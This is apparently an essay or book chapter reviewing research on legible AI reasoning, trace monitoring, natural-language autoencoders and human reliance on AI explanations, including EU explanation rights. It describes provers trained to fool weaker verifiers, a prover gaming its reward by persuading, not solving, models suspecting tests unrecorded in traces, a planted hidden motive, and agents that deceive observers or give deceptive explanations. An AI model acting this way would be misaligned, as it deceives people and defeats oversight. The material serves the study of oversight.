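Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried something similar in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

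OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where people most need to catch mistakes.

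In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a much weaker one (the verifier) judges them. The main experiments used a verifier that had taken about a thousandth of the prover's computing power to train. Ideally, the verifier's score $v$ for a solution, on a scale from 0 to 1, meets two conditions:

$$\text{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{correct}(x, z') = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, z') = 0$$

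The first says that the helpful prover $\pi$ always solves the problem $x$ correctly and the verifier accepts its solution. The second says that the verifier rejects any incorrect solution $z'$ that a similar model could write. Real models only approximate these conditions, and training alternates between two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that do.

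The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick stops working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as she is. The correct answer for the father's age is 45. An early sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. In a later round, the arithmetic was right, but the solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75.

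The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool. Without it, a prover can learn to persuade the verifier instead of solving problems. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%.

After several rounds of the full game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover was also much more accurate than the original model, but it gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model.

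Training against a small verifier program made solutions easier for people to check, which is encouraging because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. But the method needs problems with known answers, and it was tested only on grade-school mathematics. The verifier also has to be the right size. Training was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When they were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read.

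The method also makes solutions easier to check but doesn't show how the model found them. Kirchner and colleagues accept this and say correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to prove it to the reader, which they think may have lowered its accuracy. They suggest training one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a readable justification.

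### Separating the working from the explanation

Kim and Lee built a system in which a *solver* is trained only for correct answers and a *translator* rewrites its solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. The verifier should reject translations of wrong answers.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
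| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The gap between the last two rows may be partly because the single prover had no chance to work through the problem before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee point out. They tested only small models on simple mathematics. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they observed that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

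Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer. This is a much weaker requirement than giving the considerations the answer depended on. If the solver guessed 45 and the translator wrote a valid proof of 45, the translation would count as faithful. That may not matter for a mathematics problem, since the proof is good whoever found it. It matters a great deal for a loan decision, because there is usually no proof that the decision was right and the applicant wants to know the bank's actual reason.

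Bhambri and colleagues also conclude that developers should use traces only to improve a model's performance, and should produce explanations for users separately. Their ratings support the second part of this advice, because people preferred the summaries and explanations to the original traces. But a different model wrote those texts from R1's traces. It had no access to what had happened inside R1, so its texts could at best reproduce what R1 had written. Anyone who wants to check such an explanation needs the original trace and must be able to read it or have a program that can.

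Korbak and colleagues want developers to preserve readable traces so that *monitors*, usually other AI systems, can read them and flag signs of trouble. A monitor can block a harmful action or send it to a person for review. The worst harms probably require long planning, and if models can do that planning only in writing, a monitor has a chance of detecting it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* more broadly, to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

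Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readable their models' traces are, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If traces become less readable during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They would weigh readability against other goals, and would accept slightly less readable traces for a large improvement in behaviour. A firm rule against changing traces could rule out training methods that make models behave better, and a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the same reasoning internally.

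A user wants a short account of an answer, while an overseer wants evidence of how the model produced it. These two positions are compatible if the developer gives the user a separate explanation and keeps the trace for the overseer. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing traces to users would put companies under pressure to make the traces look presentable, but the paper doesn't recommend for or against showing them. The positions conflict when a developer could gain accuracy or speed by letting the trace become unreadable, which Bhambri and colleagues' advice, taken literally, would allow. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results suggest that the developer may not always have to choose between these gains and a readable trace.

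Supporters of readable traces also disagree about whether to train for them directly. Korbak and colleagues are wary of rewarding the trace itself, whereas *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training explicitly for monitorability made models easier to monitor in several settings, and that these gains were associated with greater faithfulness. The paper identifies three ways monitoring can fail: the trace may omit the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misread a clear trace. A translator could help with an unclear trace but can't recover information the model never wrote. The researchers don't yet know how well their gains would survive further training.

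### Translating internal activity into text

Language models may now be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, his team at Anthropic has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now gives more attention to research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools for examining a model's internal activity directly.

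One such tool translates that activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with an *activation*, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser $V$, turns the activation $h$ into a written description. Another copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training makes the result as close as possible to the original:

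$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) \;\rightarrow\; R(V(h)) \approx h$$

The numbers are harder to recover from a description that leaves out important information. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that when Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet, the description showed that it was already planning to end with "rabbit".

The method can therefore pick up considerations that a trace omits. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions indicated that it suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Such suspicion matters when interpreting test results because it may change how a model behaves.

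In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools.

The descriptions are post-hoc explanations, so someone has to check them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, although in practice the descriptions read as plausible English and became more informative during training. They also contain false details, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" attributed to a text that did not include it. A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but has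 no such record to check when a description misstates the model's thinking.

The tool also needs a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates. According to Anthropic, this makes it impractical to translate every token of a long transcript or to monitor a model on a large scale during training. The company's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

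## What people do with expected decisions and with explanations

A bank clerk who gets an AI system's advice on a loan has to decide whether to follow it. The advice may be what the clerk expected, or it may come with an explanation. Either can affect whether the clerk understands the system, trusts it, accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

An improvement in one of these doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people hard science and mathematics problems with answers from the reasoning model R1. Some also saw an argument for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards. In 83% of cases they said the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning trace. People can therefore feel that they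 understand a decision when they have learned nothing about how the system made it.

Trust is just as ambiguous, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. But in nine of ten medical studies covered by the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians performed worse when the AI gave them wrong advice.

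### How persuasion can raise accuracy

Suppose an AI system recommends one of two options and is right with probability $q$. A person accepts its advice with probability $a$ when it is right and rejects it with probability $r$ when it is wrong. The person's accuracy is

$$A = qa + (1-q)r$$

Now suppose an explanation simply makes people accept all advice more often, by an amount $\delta$. Then $a$ rises by $\delta$, $r$ falls by $\delta$, and accuracy changes by

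$$q\delta - (1-q)\delta = (2q-1)\delta$$

This is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. People can therefore make more accurate decisions even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant difference. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant. Each person saw only about four wrong recommendations, so the study could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

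Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. These participants accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. This happened only when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. In the best condition, people made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI.

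The same arithmetic may account for many early successes of explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87% alone. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have improved their results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admissions test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people.

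On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI showed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's top answer tended to help when the AI was right and to hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews it helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes.

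### Sources, arguments and counterarguments

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which could persuade people more than highlighted words do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

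The table compares Kim and colleagues' results with those of two other studies. In each cell, the first figure is for people who saw no explanation or sources, except that half of Mishra and colleagues' participants saw the separate verdicts in both cases.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
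| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Argument for the answer (Palod and colleagues) | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Reasoning trace (Palod and colleagues) | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |

Ideally the first percentage would rise and the second would fall. Kim and colleagues found that sources had this effect. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). In one contradictory explanation, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

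Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against an answer. People accepted the fewest wrong answers in that condition, but each condition had only 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so a fall in acceptance from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. They also conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, since people who saw traces accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones.

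### What the combined studies show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

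In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, reported in *AutoAnalysis* on a larger and newer set of studies, all using generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 results. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

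This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone ($p = 0.002$). This doesn't show that people judged the advice better, because when the AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation that only persuades will produce the same gain. The comparison was also exploratory, and studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in the 2024 analysis that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule an AI. They give the example of a series of experiments in which an AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. Working alone, people were 81% accurate on the birds and 55% on the reviews. With the AI's help, they reached 90% on the birds but only 69% on the reviews, which was worse than the AI's own score.

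### The verification argument

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these results are mixed because explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. A description of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't allow this.

In their main example, an AI predicts that a maze can be solved and draws a path through it. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can check whether the drawn one crosses a wall. If it does, the person can reject it and search for another. In contrast, when an AI highlights the words that made it classify a film review as positive, a person can't check the classification from those words alone, because they may be positive even though the review ends by calling the film terrible.

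If a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it isn't, their accuracy is

$$q + (1-q)h$$

where $h$ is their accuracy on the problems the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. With checkable answers, the person reaches $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$. Even a poor adviser can help if its mistakes are easy to detect.

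Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. The explanations did so in five, and in all five, people with AI did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it happened without explanations too. The results match the sorting perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

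Later studies partly support them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources let people check Theta's answers. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and the people who did may have been more careful anyway. The experiment's links also led mostly to accurate pages.

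People may leave an explanation unchecked because checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this in five maze studies with 731 people. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. An explanation that people could check can therefore still fail if they don't think checking is worth the effort.

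A result on LSAT questions is harder to classify. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its wrong answers that they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone. Persuasion could not have produced such a large gain, though people still failed to correct over half of the AI's mistakes.

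The result seems to fit the theory, because a reader can often test a logical argument step by step. But Bansal and colleagues' logic questions came from the same exam and also had written explanations, and those didn't help. Fok and Weld classed those explanations as ones that don't allow checking. For the theory to predict results, it needs a way to measure how much easier an explanation makes checking before anyone knows whether it improved decisions.

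The argument also applies to plans. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, a path to that exit shows only that people can reach it. Fok and Weld expect people to need the shortest paths to all three to check the answer. Similarly, a supervisor may ask whether the search robot's route is the best. Krarup and colleagues' method shows the robot's route next to the supervisor's own, which lets the supervisor compare those two routes but no others.

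For many important decisions, nobody can check the answer at the time. A loan officer can't know whether an applicant will repay, and a judge can't know whether a defendant will reoffend. An explanation may still expose a gross error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But plausible reasons don't guarantee that an AI's decision is correct, and an AI can also reach a correct decision for bad reasons.

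It can be unfair to judge people only by outcomes. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person has no special reason to doubt the AI, following it is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

### Knowing where a system goes wrong

People can also avoid an AI's mistakes by learning in advance where it makes them. Suppose one system is right in 90% of cases, but people can't tell its errors from its successes. Another is right in only 80%, and the 20% it gets wrong are the photographs taken at night. A person who is 75% accurate on those photographs can judge them and leave the rest to the AI. Together they are right in $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 95\%$ of cases. The less accurate system gives the better result, though the person has to do a fifth of the work.

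In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a battle game with AI partners that the researchers had trained to fail in specific situations. For example, one stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere before using the AI. The researchers suggest that a simpler and more consistent AI may sometimes be a better partner than a more capable one, which is a broader claim than that players benefited from knowing a particular flaw.

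*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or spends time doing the task themselves. The researchers trained models to maximise the expected value of the joint result, given the person's skill, the effort of checking and the penalty for mistakes. On several real datasets, the most accurate model did not always give the best joint result. The researchers calculated these results for an assumed human partner, so they show what is possible but not how people behave.

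Updates can undo what people have learned about a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) concerns updates that make a system more accurate overall but introduce errors where users had come to trust it. If a doctor has learned that a program is reliable for patients over 60, a new version that fails on some of those patients may do harm even if it makes fewer mistakes in total.

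People don't learn a system's weaknesses easily. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated how well AI agents performed compared with themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one kind of question to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. A short description of where a system fails might therefore be more useful than an explanation of every answer.

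Anticipating a system's errors is different from finding its decisions explicable. A program that always fails on night photographs may give answers that surprise everyone, but users know to ignore those answers. Users will rarely be surprised by a program that copies their judgements, but they are unlikely to anticipate its errors because they make the same ones.

### When an expected decision confirms a mistake

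People often treat agreement as evidence, and between independent judges it is. Suppose a supervisor picks the better of two routes 70% of the time, and a robot with its own map picks it 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they choose the same route, the chance that it is the better one is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 90\%$$

But if the robot always takes the route the supervisor expects, its choice adds no evidence and the chance is still 70%. A supervisor who doesn't know how the robot chooses may wrongly take its choice as confirmation of their judgement. They are also less likely to find the mistake by asking for an explanation, since players in the search-robot game requested fewer explanations for expected plans.

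Most reliance experiments test explanations, so there is little direct evidence on how well people judge AI decisions designed to match their expectations. Research on AI advice describes a closely related conflict. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a single model can't both maximise trust by agreeing with people and maximise joint performance by being right where they are wrong. The paper proposes using two models, one that agrees with people where that matters for keeping their trust and another that helps where their judgement is weak.

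This may work if the second model flags every serious mistake the person makes. But the trust then comes partly from cases where the system was chosen because it agreed with the person. Users who don't know this will be mistaken about how much independent support their judgements have received.

An agent could reduce the risk by reporting what it gave up to meet expectations. In the earlier notation, this is $C(\pi, M) - C^*_M$, the cost of its plan minus the cost of the best plan. The search robot could take the rubble route and add that it knows of a route ten minutes shorter. The supervisor could then decide whether to ask for a full explanation. This doesn't help if the robot's own model is wrong, because both routes may then be bad.

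### Concealment and lies

An agent that can predict what will make sense to an observer can also predict what will mislead them. A legible agent chooses actions that make its true goal seem likely to the observer. An agent hiding its goal chooses actions that make several goals seem about equally likely, and a deceptive agent chooses actions that make a false goal seem likely.

An office robot fetching coffee could therefore walk a path between the coffee and the mail for as long as possible, or start towards the mail and turn back when nobody is looking. It needs the same estimate of the observer's beliefs in every case, and only the quantity it maximises changes.

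Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to such behaviour, including agents that make their goal clear to one observer while hiding it from another. A security robot, for example, might legitimately make its patrol predictable to its owner but not to burglars. However, the researchers warn that people may treat a system as a simple tool without realising that it is modelling them. They think people would be much more guarded on social media if they realised how actively the platforms profile them.

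Explanations allow more direct deception, because an agent can tell people whatever would make its choice look best to them. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deceptive explanations affected people's beliefs about news headlines more than honest ones did. People were more likely to reject a deceptive explanation when its conclusion didn't follow from its reasons. This helps protect them from invalid arguments, but a valid argument can still start from a false claim. An agent with a good model of its listener could choose a false claim the listener already believes.

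Sreedharan and colleagues want designers to build agents with the overall aim of benefiting people. That is reasonable, but users can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether its designer adopted that aim. Requiring every correction to be true in the agent's model would prevent outright lies but not misleading omissions.

A stronger safeguard would check the explanation independently of whether the listener found it convincing. For a planner, an auditor could compare the explanation with the agent's own model and rerun the decision without the stated reason. The agent could also record its estimate of the listener's beliefs and the corrections it left out, so the auditor could see whether it had omitted a trivial detail or the one fact that would have made the listener object. These checks are much harder for a neural network, which may have no readable list of facts to compare with its explanation.

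### Reasons for people who want to contest a decision

European law gives some people a right to an explanation whether or not a decision surprised them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated their credit as too poor.

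The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

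Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in credit scoring and recruitment. People have this right when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right.

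Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal left the Article 86 date unchanged, but the right covers only high-risk systems, so it may be hard to use until the rules defining them take effect.

A rejected applicant using these rights needs to know what the decision depended on, so that they can correct a wrong figure, challenge an unlawful reason or change something before applying again. The explanation's faithfulness therefore matters more here than when someone is deciding whether to accept a single recommendation, where Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant.

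People can expect a decision without knowing the reason for it. Suppose an applicant expects a bank to refuse them because banks have always turned down people from their district. The refusal won't surprise them, but they can't tell whether the bank refused because of their address, their income or a typing error, and each calls for a different objection. Earlier unfair decisions may even have caused their low expectations.

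To deal with this, the bank can give reasons when an applicant asks, instead of sending everyone a long explanation. That way it doesn't bother people who are content with the decision. But it has to be able to find out what any decision depended on, even one that surprised nobody.
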